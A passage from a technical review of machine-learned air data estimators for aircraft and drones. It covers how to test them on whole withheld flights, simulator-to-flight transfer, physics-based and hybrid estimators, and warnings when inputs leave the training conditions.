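The order is only approximate. Withholding a whole run can be an easy test if another run at the same condition stays in the training set. Brandl's manoeuvre-based cross-validation showed, for steady sideslips, that withholding a manoeuvre can be a hard test if nobody flew anything similar. An experimenter who removes one speed from the middle of every run withholds a condition but leaves the runs' signatures in the training set. To withhold both, the experimenter has to leave out complete runs.

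The hardest test is not always the most relevant. A different wing produces different pressures at the same angle of attack, so a network trained on one aircraft may fail on another for physical reasons. If the manufacturer intends to calibrate every aircraft separately, new flights of the same aircraft in different weather and at different weights are a more informative test.

### Tests on whole flights

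In *Distributed pressure sensing based flight control for small fixed wing UAS*, Wood, Araujo-Estrada and colleagues built seven pressure ports into the wing of a model aircraft with a 1.5 m span. They trained networks on wind-tunnel data and four outdoor flights, then tested them on four other complete flights, with a vane and a pitot tube as references. For comparison, they also estimated the angle of attack from a single port near the leading edge, using a linear formula fitted in the wind tunnel.

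| RMS error | Four training flights | Four new flights |
|---|---|---|
| Network, airspeed | 0.40 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Network, angle of attack | 0.78° | 1.79° |
| Single-port formula, angle of attack | 1.76° | 2.81° |

The network's errors roughly doubled on the new flights. The error of the single-port formula also rose, by 60%, and recognition cannot explain that increase because the formula used no flight data. The new flights must have been harder, or the reference worse, though partial recognition of the old flights could still explain some of the network's increase. Wood and colleagues found signs of both harder flights and a worse reference. Some conditions lay outside the range of the training data, and the vane appeared to have a zeroing error on one of the new flights. Above 10°, the network's error was about the same on the old flights (3.9°) as on the new ones (3.7°).

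One result does suggest that the network relied on something specific to its training flights. When Wood and colleagues retrained it without the only port on the underside of the wing, the training error rose from 0.88° to 1.20°, but the error on new flights fell from 1.79° to 1.56°. These changes are small, though, and could be due to randomness in training.

Bang and colleagues trained on a single 69-minute flight of the G70 ultralight and tested on three others of 54 to 69 minutes. Their network received attitude, accelerations, rotation rates and control positions, but no pressures. The root-mean-square errors on the three flights were 1.1–1.7 m/s in airspeed, 0.8–1.2° in angle of attack and 1.2–2.0° in sideslip. They had also used one of these flights to choose the network's settings, which could have lowered its errors. But all three errors were even lower on the next flight, which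 they had not used for this.

This is good evidence that a network can stay reasonably accurate on a new recording, since no window from the three test flights was in the training data. But all four flights used the same aircraft, and Bang and colleagues did not test the network above about 30 m/s, the highest speed in its training data. Neither they nor Wood and colleagues tried a trained network on a different aircraft.

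Whole-flight tests are also appearing in work on small drones, where networks usually estimate velocity over the ground. *Learning-based Airflow Inertial Odometry for MAVs using Thermal Anemometers* (2025) uses four flights of about three minutes each, with two for training, one for validation and one for the test. *AirIO* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "seen" flights, which supply both training and test data, from "unseen" ones. The earlier methods it compares overfitted and failed on the unseen flights, while the AirIO network generalised well.

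*Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) goes further by withholding whole trajectory shapes, such as every figure-of-eight or every circle, in eight separate test sets. The researchers chose their filter settings on validation flights alone and ran the test flights only once, because trying many settings on the test flights and keeping the best would in effect be training on them.

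An experimenter can also withhold whole airspeeds from the training data. *A Narwhal-Inspired Sensing-to-Control Framework for Small Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2025), which tests a small aircraft in a wind tunnel, withholds 9 m/s, a speed inside the training range, and others beyond it, including 14 m/s. The models estimate forces and torques from the sensors. The model with no built-in structure clearly overfitted, and its errors grew markedly at higher speeds.

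### From the simulator or wind tunnel to flight

A simulator generates sensor noise from a formula and turbulence from one model, and its engine and propeller respond in exactly the same way every time. A network can rely on these regularities and still do well on thousands of new simulated flights.

Lerro, Battipede and colleagues (2020), in *Aerodynamic angle estimation*, compared results from simulation with results from real flights. They trained one pair of networks on simulated flights of a DHC-2 Beaver, a light utility aircraft, and another pair on real flights of the G70. Each network corrected a simple initial estimate of angle of attack or sideslip. The standard deviation of the angle-of-attack error was between 0.003° and 0.14° in simulation, depending on the test, and between 0.61° and 0.92° in flight. The average in flight was about 12 times the average in simulation for angle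 of attack, and about 27 times for sideslip.

The networks reduced the spread of the angle-of-attack error by 41–55% in flight, compared with 66–84% in simulation. This comparison does not test transfer, because no network trained in the simulator was used on the aircraft. The aircraft and the manoeuvres also differed, and the researchers chose the flight manoeuvres for training and testing by trial and error. Still, the results show that a good score in simulation is a poor guide to accuracy in flight. The real recordings contained engine vibration, disturbed air from the propeller and signals sampled at different rates, which the researchers had to align.

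In *Learning-based Air Data System for Safe and Efficient Control* (2018), Choromanski, Sindhwani and colleagues at Google and X, Alphabet's research laboratory, moved networks from simulation to flight. They used a delivery drone with 12 hover motors, two forward motors and fixed wings. Their network received the last half-second of 22 signals, including attitude, accelerations, GPS velocity and motor commands, and learned to reproduce the airspeed measured by a pitot tube. Each training set contained 20 missions, and the mixed set had ten real and ten simulated. The test missions were separate.

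| Training data | Test data | Average error (m/s) | Mean squared error (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 1.74 | 4.79 |
| Real | Real | 2.25 | 16.37 |
| Simulated | Real | 3.15 | 15.13 |
| Mixed | Real | 2.17 | 8.46 |

The simulation-trained networks had an average error of 1.74 m/s in simulated tests and 3.15 m/s in real ones, an increase of 81%. Part of that increase comes from real flights being harder, since even networks trained on real data had an average error of 2.25 m/s on them. The difference between 3.15 and 2.25 m/s is a better measure of how much error training in the simulator added.

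Even the difference of 0.08 m/s between real and mixed training is too small to mean anything. The 2.25 m/s figure is an average over eight tests, whose errors ranged from 0.76 to 6.05 m/s, and its standard error is about 0.6 m/s. Without the worst test, the average would be 1.70 m/s. The mixed result is still encouraging, because the network did about as well with ten real missions and ten simulated ones as with 20 real ones. The large drop in mean squared error is less convincing, because a single test accounts for nearly two thirds of the 16.37.

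Choromanski and colleagues also tested a simulation-trained network on two flights in which a pilot deliberately flew speed profiles unlike those in the training data. The average errors were 2.04 and 1.59 m/s, close to the result for ordinary simulated missions. This is evidence that the network had not merely memorised the usual mission sequence of take-off, cruise and delivery.

A much simpler model can memorise little of its training data. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) estimates airspeed as $\beta_1\omega + \beta_2 P^2/\omega^5$, where $\omega$ is the propeller's rotation speed, $P$ is its power, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the only adjustable numbers. The discrepancies on an unseen test flight were small, and were most noticeable in the second half, when the angle of attack was too large for the method's small-angle assumption to hold.

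Wind tunnels can also introduce errors into training data. Borup, Fossen and Johansen (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Air Data Parameters*, embedded low-cost pressure sensors in the surface of a small drone and trained neural networks and linear regressions to estimate airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip. They trained some models on wind-tunnel data and others on flight data, then tested them on a separate benchmark flight. Training on flight data gave lower errors, and the tunnel data had several potential sources of error that would need correcting. The networks did only slightly better than the regressions.

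This fits the idea that networks learn the features of a tunnel, but a tunnel-trained estimator could do worse in flight for simpler reasons. Wood and colleagues, for example, mounted their aircraft rigidly in the tunnel, with the motor off and the control surfaces in neutral. The aircraft stalled at about 12° in the tunnel but at about 9° in one outdoor test. Between those angles, the wing can have attached flow in the tunnel and separated flow outdoors, so an estimator could learn the tunnel's pressures perfectly and still be wrong in flight.

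Some errors after a move are slowly varying offsets, which are easier to correct. A related doctoral thesis, *Air Data Estimation for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, uses Kalman filters to estimate such offsets from satellite navigation, inertial signals and heading. In turbulent wind, the filters settled on the right correction only if the aircraft manoeuvred enough, so the method helps least in long stretches of straight flight.

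### When the estimate steers the aircraft

In the four comparisons from Google and X, the pitot tube still supplied the airspeed to the drone's controller. The controller uses airspeed to determine how to roll the drone, relying on the hover motors at low speed, when the ailerons have little effect. The network's inputs included the commands to both the motors and the ailerons. Those commands carried some information about the pitot reading, which the network may have used to reproduce that reading. Choromanski and colleagues found that a network given only the commands was a good baseline, although it often made large errors during transients. Once the network replaces the pitot tube, the commands depend on its own earlier estimates and no longer provide independent information about the pitot reading.

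The aircraft also starts to fly differently. Suppose the controller is trying to hold 25 m/s and the estimate is 2 m/s too high. The controller slows the aircraft until the estimate reads 25 m/s. The training flights, controlled with an accurate pitot tube, may contain few examples of cruising at this lower speed, so the error may grow as the aircraft slows. Let $b_0$ be the error at the intended speed, and suppose it grows by $s$ for every 1 m/s below that speed. The aircraft then settles at a speed that is too low by $e = b_0 + se$, or

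$$e = \frac{b_0}{1-s} .$$

With $b_0 = 2$ m/s and $s = 0.5$, the final error is 4 m/s, twice the error that a test with the pitot tube in control would have shown. If $s$ reaches 1, the speed keeps falling until something else, possibly a stall, stops it.

Choromanski and colleagues disconnected the pitot tube from the controller and flew a mission with four 180° turns in gusts of 8 m/s. The drone closely followed the path it had taken with the pitot tube connected, and they report consistent results on other missions. This shows that a feedback loop does not necessarily magnify the error. But following a path is a fairly weak test of airspeed accuracy, because the controller can use GPS to correct position even when the airspeed is off by a metre or two per second.

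To reduce the mismatch, they used dataset aggregation, which adds data from flights that the estimator itself has influenced. They first trained a network on about ten real missions and let it supply the airspeed on 20 simulated missions. The pitot tube kept recording but no longer affected the flight. They paired the signals from these missions with the recorded pitot speeds, added them to the original data and retrained the network. If the first network had made the aircraft fly too slowly, the new training set would contain that slow flight with the correct label. The retrained network will steer the aircraft slightly differently, so engineers can repeat the process until the errors stop falling.

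After one round, the retrained network was significantly more accurate on five new missions of four to five minutes each, in an 8 m/s wind. It may have improved because it had learned the simulator, rather than because retraining corrected the feedback loop. The original network trained only on real missions, while the retrained one also used 20 simulated missions, and the fixed wind and randomly placed waypoints of the five test missions suggest that they were simulated too. A fair comparison would add 20 simulated missions, flown using pitot-tube measurements for control, to the original network's training data, then test both networks on real flights.

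## Whether more data is enough or physics must be built in

Engineers disagree about how to make an estimator accurate in conditions missing from its training data. Some expect more varied data and repeated retraining to be enough. Others want to use equations for part of the relationship between signals and airspeed, because equations can hold in conditions where nobody has collected data. Retraining works well when engineers can record labelled data in the new conditions. Equations need far less data, but each depends on assumptions about the wind, the airflow or the machinery that fail in some part of flight.

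### Retraining on new conditions

Yılmaz and Bekemeyer of the German Aerospace Center tested retraining on simulated data in *Predicting onflow parameters using transfer learning for domain and task adaptation* (online November 2025). They computed the steady flow past an airfoil at speeds from 40 to 70 m/s and angles of attack from −15° to 17°. The largest dataset had 1,024 cases spread evenly over that range, or about one for every degree and metre per second. They used a shallow and a deep convolutional architecture, with separate networks for angle and speed. The networks took the pressure at 75 points on the airfoil's surface as input.

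Inside the range, more data helped up to a point. With 128 cases, the errors were too large for practical use. The deep network reached an average error of roughly 0.1° or 0.1 m/s with 256 cases and improved little after that. The shallow network needed all 1,024 cases to come close to that error.

To change the physics slightly, Yılmaz and Bekemeyer then trained the networks on flows from one turbulence model and tested them on flows from another. A turbulence model is a set of equations that approximates the average effect of eddies, which simulations of this kind use because they do not compute every eddy. The two models gave nearly identical flows at low angles but differed once the air separated from the surface. The networks' average errors grew by as much as ten times.

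The angle estimates stayed accurate at low angles but not at high ones, as one would expect. The speed estimates were poor more generally. One possible reason is that surface pressures, measured relative to the surrounding air, grow with the square of the speed. At 55 m/s, a 2% difference in pressure therefore corresponds to a speed difference of 0.55 m/s, several times the original error.

Yılmaz and Bekemeyer adapted the trained networks with transfer learning, freezing the early layers and retraining the last two on 1,024 cases from the second turbulence model. The errors on that model's flows were then about as low as the original errors on the first model's flows.

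This succeeded, but it required retraining the last two layers, which hold 98.7% of the shallow network's weights and 70.4% of the deep one's. Yılmaz and Bekemeyer reply that this differs from retraining nearly everything, because the convolutional layers that extract features from the pressures stay fixed. The new dataset was also as large as the original one, and they did not report how accurate a network trained from scratch on the new cases would have been. They therefore demonstrated a saving in time but not in data. Retraining the shallow angle network took about 22 seconds, compared with 59 for the original training.

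The retrained networks also lost their accuracy on the original flows. Retraining changed the weights to fit the new cases, and the squared error did not penalise mistakes on the old ones. This matters for an aircraft that alternates between conditions, because an estimator retrained on winter flights could be less accurate the following summer.

Another of their tests suggests that keeping the old data in the training set largely prevents this. They sorted the cases by angle or speed, trained on the lower half, and withheld the upper half. If the cases were evenly spread, the upper half covered angles above about 1° or speeds above about 55 m/s. The networks extrapolated badly, and for angle the errors grew as the flow separated. When the researchers retrained on both halves together, errors on the upper half fell substantially, by a factor of ten for the shallow network. On the lower half,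 the shallow network improved, while the deep one stayed about the same for speed and got worse for angle. Their conclusion that accuracy improved on both halves is therefore true only of the shallow network.

Retraining helped least with noise. The researchers made ten noisy copies of every case, 10,240 in all, and used them to retrain the networks that had been trained on clean data. Errors remained much higher than in the other tests, and the networks also became less accurate on clean data, especially as the noise increased. The copies added no new speeds or angles, and retraining cannot remove the ambiguity that noise creates.

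This study covered only steady flow, so it cannot show whether retraining helps in transients. Retraining also needs labels, which in real flight come from a working vane or pitot probe. If the estimator is a backup for a probe that has just iced over, no labels are available for the new condition, so engineers have to foresee that condition and fly it beforehand.

### Stretching the data they have

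Physical laws can sometimes be used to create labelled data without another flight or simulation. *AdaField* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the pressure on cars, then adapted it to trains and aircraft wings. The cars were simulated at only one speed, 30 m/s, while the trains ran at up to 100 m/s. To cover more speeds, the researchers used a scaling law for steady, incompressible flow. If an object becomes $c$ times smaller and moves $c$ times faster, its pressure coefficient (the pressure relative to the surrounding air, divided by the dynamic pressure) stays the same at every point. One simulated car therefore provides correct examples for a series of sizes and speeds, here from 6 to 96 m/s.

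With no trains in its training data, the network predicted suction on a train's nose, where the oncoming air should push, unless it had been trained with the rescaled examples, in which case it predicted the right pattern. Even after some of the new data was added to the training, including the rescaled examples reduced the error by about a third for trains and 15% for wings.

Engineers cannot apply this law directly to an airspeed sensor, because the aircraft has a fixed size and the law would only generate data for a smaller, faster copy. To extend one aircraft's data to other speeds, they have to assume that the pressure coefficients do not change with speed at a fixed angle. They can then turn a case at 55 m/s into one at 70 m/s by multiplying every pressure difference by $(70/55)^2$, or 1.62. In the German study, this would have filled in most of the withheld speeds with almost no effort.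 It could not have filled in the withheld angles, because the rule does not predict where the air separates. The assumption is weakest near stall, where separation depends on the Reynolds number and therefore on speed, and it also fails at high subsonic speeds, where the air compresses.

Domain randomisation makes fewer assumptions about the flow. Engineers train on many simulated versions of the vehicle and its surroundings, drawing the noise, wind or mass at random and hoping that the variation covers real conditions. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) trained networks to race drones and tested them on a real course. Without randomisation, the drone missed the gates. Randomising the simulated drone's properties by 10% gave the best results, and 30% gave worse ones, because a network that has to suit very different drones cannot be ideal for any of them.

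The range of variation also has to include the real values. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) concludes that training must cover the winds a drone will meet, and that most of the remaining mismatch comes from the model of the vehicle (motors, propellers and sensors), not the model of the wind. Both studies concern control, but the same problem affects estimation. Brandl's simulated ultralight, whose data did not help, pitched up and down at a frequency about a quarter too low, so varying that frequency by 10% would not have reached the real value.

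### Equations for any aircraft

Engineers at the Polytechnic University of Turin have derived the flow angles from equations of motion that contain no aerodynamic coefficients. They call the method model-free because it needs no model of the particular aircraft. *Assessment of global and local neural network's performance for model-free estimation* (Lerro and de Pasquale, 2023) explains the equations and compares ways of solving them.

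The idea is that acceleration changes an aircraft's speed only if part of it lies along the direction of motion. Let $\mathbf a$ be the acceleration after subtracting gravity, $V$ the airspeed, and $\mathbf e$ a vector of length one that points where the aircraft is moving through the air. If the wind is constant,

$$\dot V = \mathbf e\cdot\mathbf a .$$

Instruments measure $\dot V$ and $\mathbf a$ in the aircraft's own axes. The unknown is $\mathbf e$, whose components in those axes are $(\cos\beta\cos\alpha,\ \sin\beta,\ \cos\beta\sin\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle of attack and $\beta$ the sideslip.

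Suppose an aircraft with its wings level and no sideslip accelerates at 5 m/s² perpendicular to its cabin floor, toward the roof. If its angle of attack is 5°, its airspeed falls by $5\sin 5°$, or 0.44 m/s, every second. Measuring that rate and the acceleration gives the angle without any knowledge of the wing.

One equation cannot determine two angles, so the method applies the same relation at an earlier time $\tau$. The velocity then was the present velocity minus the acceleration accumulated since, which gives

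$$V_t\,\mathbf e_t\cdot\mathbf a_\tau = V_\tau\dot V_\tau + \mathbf a_\tau\cdot\int_\tau^t \mathbf a\,dT .$$

The method uses gyroscope readings to account for the aircraft's rotation between the two times. Lerro and de Pasquale used three equations, one each for the present moment, 10 milliseconds earlier and 20 milliseconds earlier.

In steady, straight flight, the acceleration is zero and any pair of angles satisfies the equations. The method therefore needs a manoeuvre, which is where many learned estimators do worst. Lerro and de Pasquale consider the angle of attack reliable only if the vertical acceleration exceeds 0.5 m/s² for at least a second. They apply a similar rule to sideslip and also check that the equations differ enough from one another. In the example above, an error of 0.04 m/s² in $\dot V$ shifts the angle by about half a degree, but at an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² it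 shifts the angle by 4.6°.

The assumption of constant wind fails in gusts. A steady wind has no effect, however strong, but a headwind that strengthens by 0.5 m/s every second would shift the angle in the example by almost 6°. The equations also need airspeed from a pitot probe, so they cannot replace a blocked one.

Lerro and de Pasquale compared three solvers on simulated flights: an iterative algorithm that adjusts a guess until the equations hold as closely as possible; a "global" neural network, in which every unit can respond to inputs anywhere in the range; and a "local" network built from radial basis functions. They trained the networks on three manoeuvres and tested all the solvers on a fourth, both with clean inputs and with noise and bias based on tests of real sensors. About 95% of the estimates had errors no larger than those in the table.

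| Solver | Angle of attack, clean inputs | Angle of attack, noisy inputs | Sideslip, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 0.02° | 21.0° | 37.4° |
| Global network, trained on clean inputs | 1.11° | over 90° | over 90° |
| Local network, trained on clean inputs | 1.23° | 1.42° | 1.91° |
| Global network, trained on noisy inputs | 2.47° | 2.44° | 3.11° |
| Local network, trained on noisy inputs | 0.94° | 0.98° | 2.23° |

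The equations are almost perfect with clean inputs, but the iterative solver is useless with realistic noise. The acceleration barely changes in 10 milliseconds, so the three equations are nearly identical, and noise swamps the tiny differences the solver depends on. Spacing the equations further apart in time would help, but it would also give the wind more time to change.

Training on noisy inputs, a simple form of domain randomisation, greatly reduced the global network's errors but did not make it accurate. The local network tolerated noise even when trained without it. Each of its units responds less as an input moves away from the unit's centre, which limits how much an unusual input can change the output. Lerro and de Pasquale wanted 95% of errors below 1° and none above 2°. Only the local network trained on noisy inputs met this target for angle of attack, and no solver met it for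 sideslip with noisy inputs.

They argue that such a network would work on any aircraft at any speed because the equations do. But a network fitted to three manoeuvres approximates the equations' solution only near its training inputs, so the range of conditions in the training data still matters. The test used the same simulated aircraft as the training, and the angle-of-attack results come from only 4.5 seconds of flight.

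### Airspeed from a propeller

A propeller offers a way to estimate airspeed without a pitot probe. The formula in *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback*, $V = \beta_1\omega + \beta_2P^2/\omega^5$, has only two coefficients because physics determines most of its form. When a propeller turns at a fixed rate, faster oncoming air meets the blades at a shallower angle, so the motor needs less power. Dividing the formula by $\omega$ gives

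$$\frac{V}{\omega} = \beta_1 + \beta_2\left(\frac{P}{\omega^3}\right)^2 ,$$

which relates two standard quantities in propeller theory, the advance ratio (how far the aircraft moves per turn, in propeller diameters) and the power coefficient. The researchers let an algorithm choose the terms from a long list, with a penalty for each extra one, and these two survived.

With the coefficients from one of their calibrations, a propeller turning at 600 radians per second and absorbing 20 watts implies an airspeed of 11.8 m/s. If it absorbs 25 watts at the same rotation rate, the implied airspeed is about 9.8 m/s.

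That calibration needed no airspeed sensor. The researchers recorded GPS velocity during a flight with turns and solved for the two coefficients and the wind together, assuming constant, horizontal wind. On a separate flight, the root-mean-square error was 0.53 m/s, the same as after calibration with a pitot tube. With coefficients from simulation alone, the error was 0.88 m/s, which the researchers consider good enough for a safe first flight.

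They also tried a formula with three coefficients. It did just as well when calibrated with a pitot tube, but when calibrated by GPS, its error almost doubled, to 0.97 m/s, and one coefficient changed sign. Even one extra coefficient can make a model less reliable when the calibration data are imperfect.

The formula fails when the aircraft moves forward by less than about a fifth of a propeller diameter per turn. The power coefficient peaks there, so two airspeeds, one on each side of the peak, can produce the same reading. Hovering falls in this region. A sudden burst of throttle at low speed can also put the aircraft there, because the propeller speeds up before the aircraft does. The formula assumes air meets the propeller nearly head-on, and the researchers suggest using it only below an angle of attack of about 25°. They also treat the motor's efficiency as constant. If the propeller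 in the example really received 18 watts instead of 20, the estimate would be about 0.7 m/s too low.

The formula also has no term for air density, so calibration includes its effect in the coefficients. At 3,000 m, the air is about 26% less dense than at sea level, so the same propeller at the same speed draws 26% less power. Coefficients fitted at sea level would give 13.4 m/s instead of 11.8 m/s. Theory shows how $\beta_2$ depends on density, so an engineer can correct the coefficient with a short calculation. A neural network trained only at sea level would have the same error, but it would have no coefficient that an engineer could adjust for density.

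### Networks that correct an equation

A hybrid estimator calculates an estimate from a physical equation and uses a neural network to predict the error in that estimate. The network then has less to learn, and the equation still supplies a reasonable value where the network has learned nothing useful.

*A Residual Learning Approach for Unsteady Aerodynamic Load Prediction* (Sanghi and Cesnik, 2026) tested this on simulations of the same airfoil as the German study. It predicted lift from the airfoil's motion, the reverse of a sensor's task. The equation was Wagner's classical formula for how lift builds up after a thin wing changes its angle. The formula assumes attached, incompressible flow, but the simulations ran at about 70% of the speed of sound, with shock waves moving over the surface. On three benchmark motions, the formula alone had an average error of 34% of the range of lift.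 A network that corrected the formula had an error of 5.4%, compared with 6.5% for a network that predicted lift directly.

The difference was larger when training left out a whole type of motion. Without any of the 24 simple sine-wave motions in training, the direct network's error on them rose to about 9%, from 5.7% when only one at a time was missing. The hybrid's error stayed at about 4.6%. For short pulses, the result depended on the random start of training. The hybrid had the lower error on all six pulses in the best run and the higher error on all six in the worst. A formula can therefore help a great deal even when its assumptions are violated, but it helps least reliably with sudden changes.

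The comparison also favours the hybrid somewhat, because Sanghi and Cesnik gave it part of the answer by shifting Wagner's lift for each motion so that its average matched the simulated average. They report that a fit based on the motion and flow conditions captured these shifts well enough, but an estimator using that fit in flight would also take on its errors.

In *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025), which predicts the motion of tiny drones, the physical model and the corrected physical model both drifted less than the purely neural models. *Physics-informed data-driven nonlinear unsteady aerodynamic modelling at high angles of attack* (2026) reports that at large angles of attack, where the equations are least reliable, combining physics and data was more accurate and generalised better than using differential equations or a recurrent network alone.

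A hybrid also allows engineers to cap the network's contribution. If the correction can never exceed $c$, then

$$|\text{final error}| \le |\text{error of the equation}| + c .$$

If the equation is accurate to 2° and the network's correction is capped at 1.5°, the final error cannot exceed 3.5°, whatever the network outputs. A network that produces the whole estimate has no comparable limit. However, the cap also limits how much error the network can remove. If the equation is wrong by 5°, even a perfect network can reduce the error only to 3.5°.

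The guarantee therefore depends on the equation's accuracy. Brandl and Battipede's MIDAS network was a hybrid with no cap on its correction. A vertical wind of 15 m/s made its initial estimate wrong by 14°, so a 3° cap would have left an error of at least 11°. Engineers have to show that the equation stays within its stated error everywhere the estimator will work, including in gusts and near stall.

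Capping the output also does not guarantee stable flight. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) adds a learned correction to a drone's ordinary controller and limits it to 15% of hover thrust and 5° of tilt, among other limits, but notes that this bounds only the command, not the stability of the whole system. A correction that swings between its limits several times a second could destabilise a controller even if every value is within them. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) uses spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. This addresses sudden jumps more directly, because a small change in the signals can then cause only a limited change in the correction.

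Physics can also be used to check the network's estimates. Bang and colleagues passed their network's estimates for the G70 ultralight to a Kalman filter, which used the equations of motion to predict the next airspeed and angles. When an estimate differed too much from the prediction, the filter discarded it and used the prediction instead. They tested this on a real flight recording with artificial outliers and delays of about three seconds. The filter reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.20 to 1.14 m/s in airspeed, from 0.90° to 0.82° in angle of attack and from 1.30° to 1.27° in sideslip. These gains are small. A slowly growing error would be harder to reject, because each accepted estimate pulls the next prediction towards it. The equations also leave out changes in the wind, so the filter could reject a correct estimate in a gust.

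### Choosing between them

| Approach | Data needed | Behaviour outside the data | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Labelled cases in every new condition, 1,024 in the German study | Errors up to ten times larger with another turbulence model | Hard: engineers have to test it throughout the range |
| Flow-angle equations with an iterative solver | None from the aircraft | Valid for any aircraft, but only while it accelerates in a nearly constant wind, and far too sensitive to noise | Easy: they can calculate the effect of each sensor's error |
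| Local network that solves those equations | Simulated manoeuvres | Tolerates noise, but its accuracy on other aircraft is unknown | Moderate: they can put its answer back into the equations |
| Propeller formula | One flight with GPS | Good in forward flight, ambiguous near hover | Easy: they can plot the whole formula |
| Equation with a capped correction | Enough to learn the equation's errors | Error no larger than the equation's error plus the cap | Moderate: they can check the equation and the cap separately |

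None of these studies compared the approaches on the same flights, so their reported errors can't be used to rank the approaches. The choice depends more on which condition is missing from the training data than on those errors. For speeds beyond the training range in attached flow, simple physics is usually the better choice, because the square law relating pressure to airspeed replaces hundreds of labelled cases. Near stall, engineers need data from the aircraft itself, because no simple equation gives the exact angle at which its wing stalls, and two turbulence models gave different results even for a single airfoil.

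For transients, the better approach depends on whether the aircraft is manoeuvring or the air is gusting. The flow-angle equations become informative when the aircraft manoeuvres, but a gust violates their main assumption. A network trained on data from gusty air might do better in a gust, if the gust measurably affects the network's inputs.

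## Whether an estimator can tell that it has left its training conditions

No training set covers every condition an aircraft will meet, so engineers also want a warning when an estimate is likely to be wrong. An ordinary network outputs an airspeed and an angle of attack for any set of signals, including signals from a broken sensor, without providing such a warning.

In some applications, software can compare a network's output with what happens next. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks the errors of a traffic-prediction network once the traffic has moved. An air data estimator gets no such feedback in flight unless a working probe is on board, and the estimator matters most when the probe has failed. A warning therefore has to come from the input signals, from the way networks respond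 to them, or from other instruments. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call checking the inputs a prerequisite for any performance guarantee.

It is hard to distinguish a faulty sensor from an unfamiliar manoeuvre by checking the estimator's inputs. If the pressure at one port on a wing suddenly changes, the port may have clogged, or the air may have started to separate there in a manoeuvre that nobody flew during training. The software should ignore a clogged port and use the others, but if the air has separated, the port's reading is correct and ignoring it would discard the best evidence of an approaching stall.

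### Distance from the training data

The simplest warning measures how far the current signals $x$ are from the nearest training example $x_i$ and sounds an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert > T .$$

Brandl's density-closeness measure is a relative of this test that also counts the examples nearby.

Suppose an estimator uses two pressure differences, one that responds mainly to angle of attack and one that responds mainly to sideslip, each divided by its standard deviation. Its training data form a cross, as Brandl's did, with each signal reaching 3 only while the other stays within 0.5 of zero. A new reading of (2, 2) is inside both ranges but 1.5 away from the nearest point on the cross. If nearly all familiar readings lie within 0.3 of a training example, the engineer can catch the new reading by setting $T$ to 0.3, but would miss it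 by checking each signal separately. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) likewise found that no single input revealed the failures of a network that predicts how fast a processor will run.

The test misses a fault that produces a reading like those in the training data. If the first sensor sticks at zero while the aircraft is at (2, 2), the network receives (0, 2), which is on the cross. The distance is then close to zero, although the estimated angle of attack is badly wrong.

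Distance is also hard to define for vibration data. Each window in the Sandia experiment contains 192,000 numbers, and turbulence is random, so two windows from the same run can be far apart when compared number by number. Engineers usually measure the distance between features, which are much shorter lists of numbers that a network computes in its later layers. But the network learned those features to fit its training data, so it may give an unfamiliar window nearly the same features as a familiar one, and the distance between them will then be small.

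A new recording can still resemble the training data. *A Priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models* (2024) applied a nearest-neighbour test to a network that models turbulent flames. For one flame missing from the training data, no point was far enough from the training examples to count as unfamiliar, so good accuracy on that flame was no evidence that the network could extrapolate. The same test would show whether a withheld flight contains anything new.

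### Disagreement between separately trained networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the data constrain them and can differ elsewhere, so a large standard deviation among their outputs is a sign that the estimator may have left its training conditions. If five networks give 60, 61, 59, 60 and 60 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.7 m/s. If they give 52, 66, 59, 71 and 60 m/s, it is 7.2 m/s, and the average of 61.6 m/s deserves little confidence.

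Dropout is a substitute that takes less computation. The software runs a single network many times, disabling a different random selection of its units each time, and measures the spread of the results.

*Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues, describes ensembles of neural networks that predict temperatures and oxygen levels in an airliner's fuel tanks, using data from 12,000 simulated flights. The researchers left maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels, out of the training data. The networks in an ensemble disagreed noticeably more about these flights than about ordinary ones, so their disagreement helped identify the unfamiliar conditions. The ensembles were still overconfident at times, and the share of true values inside their 95% intervals kept improving until they had about 23 networks.

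The networks in an ensemble can also give similar wrong answers, because they share training data and inputs. If several copies of Brandl and Battipede's network were trained on the same windless flights, they would all start from the same wrong guess in a vertical wind and could all make similar, inadequate corrections.

The network in *Low-Order Flow Reconstruction and Uncertainty Quantification in Disturbed Aerodynamics* outputs a variance with each estimate and is run many times with dropout. The average of those variances measures the effect of sensor noise. The variance of the estimates across runs measures how poorly the training data constrain the network, and only this variance is a reason to suspect unfamiliar conditions.

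The spread can also be useful without an alarm. *Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments* (2026) passes a network's uncertainty to a drone's Kalman filter, which can then give less weight to uncertain estimates, but this works only if the uncertainty rises when the error does.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

No published test appears to measure how often warnings based on distance from the training data, or on disagreement within an ensemble, fail on a learned airspeed or angle-of-attack estimator. The closest evidence comes from networks that do the reverse, predicting the air flow from known conditions.

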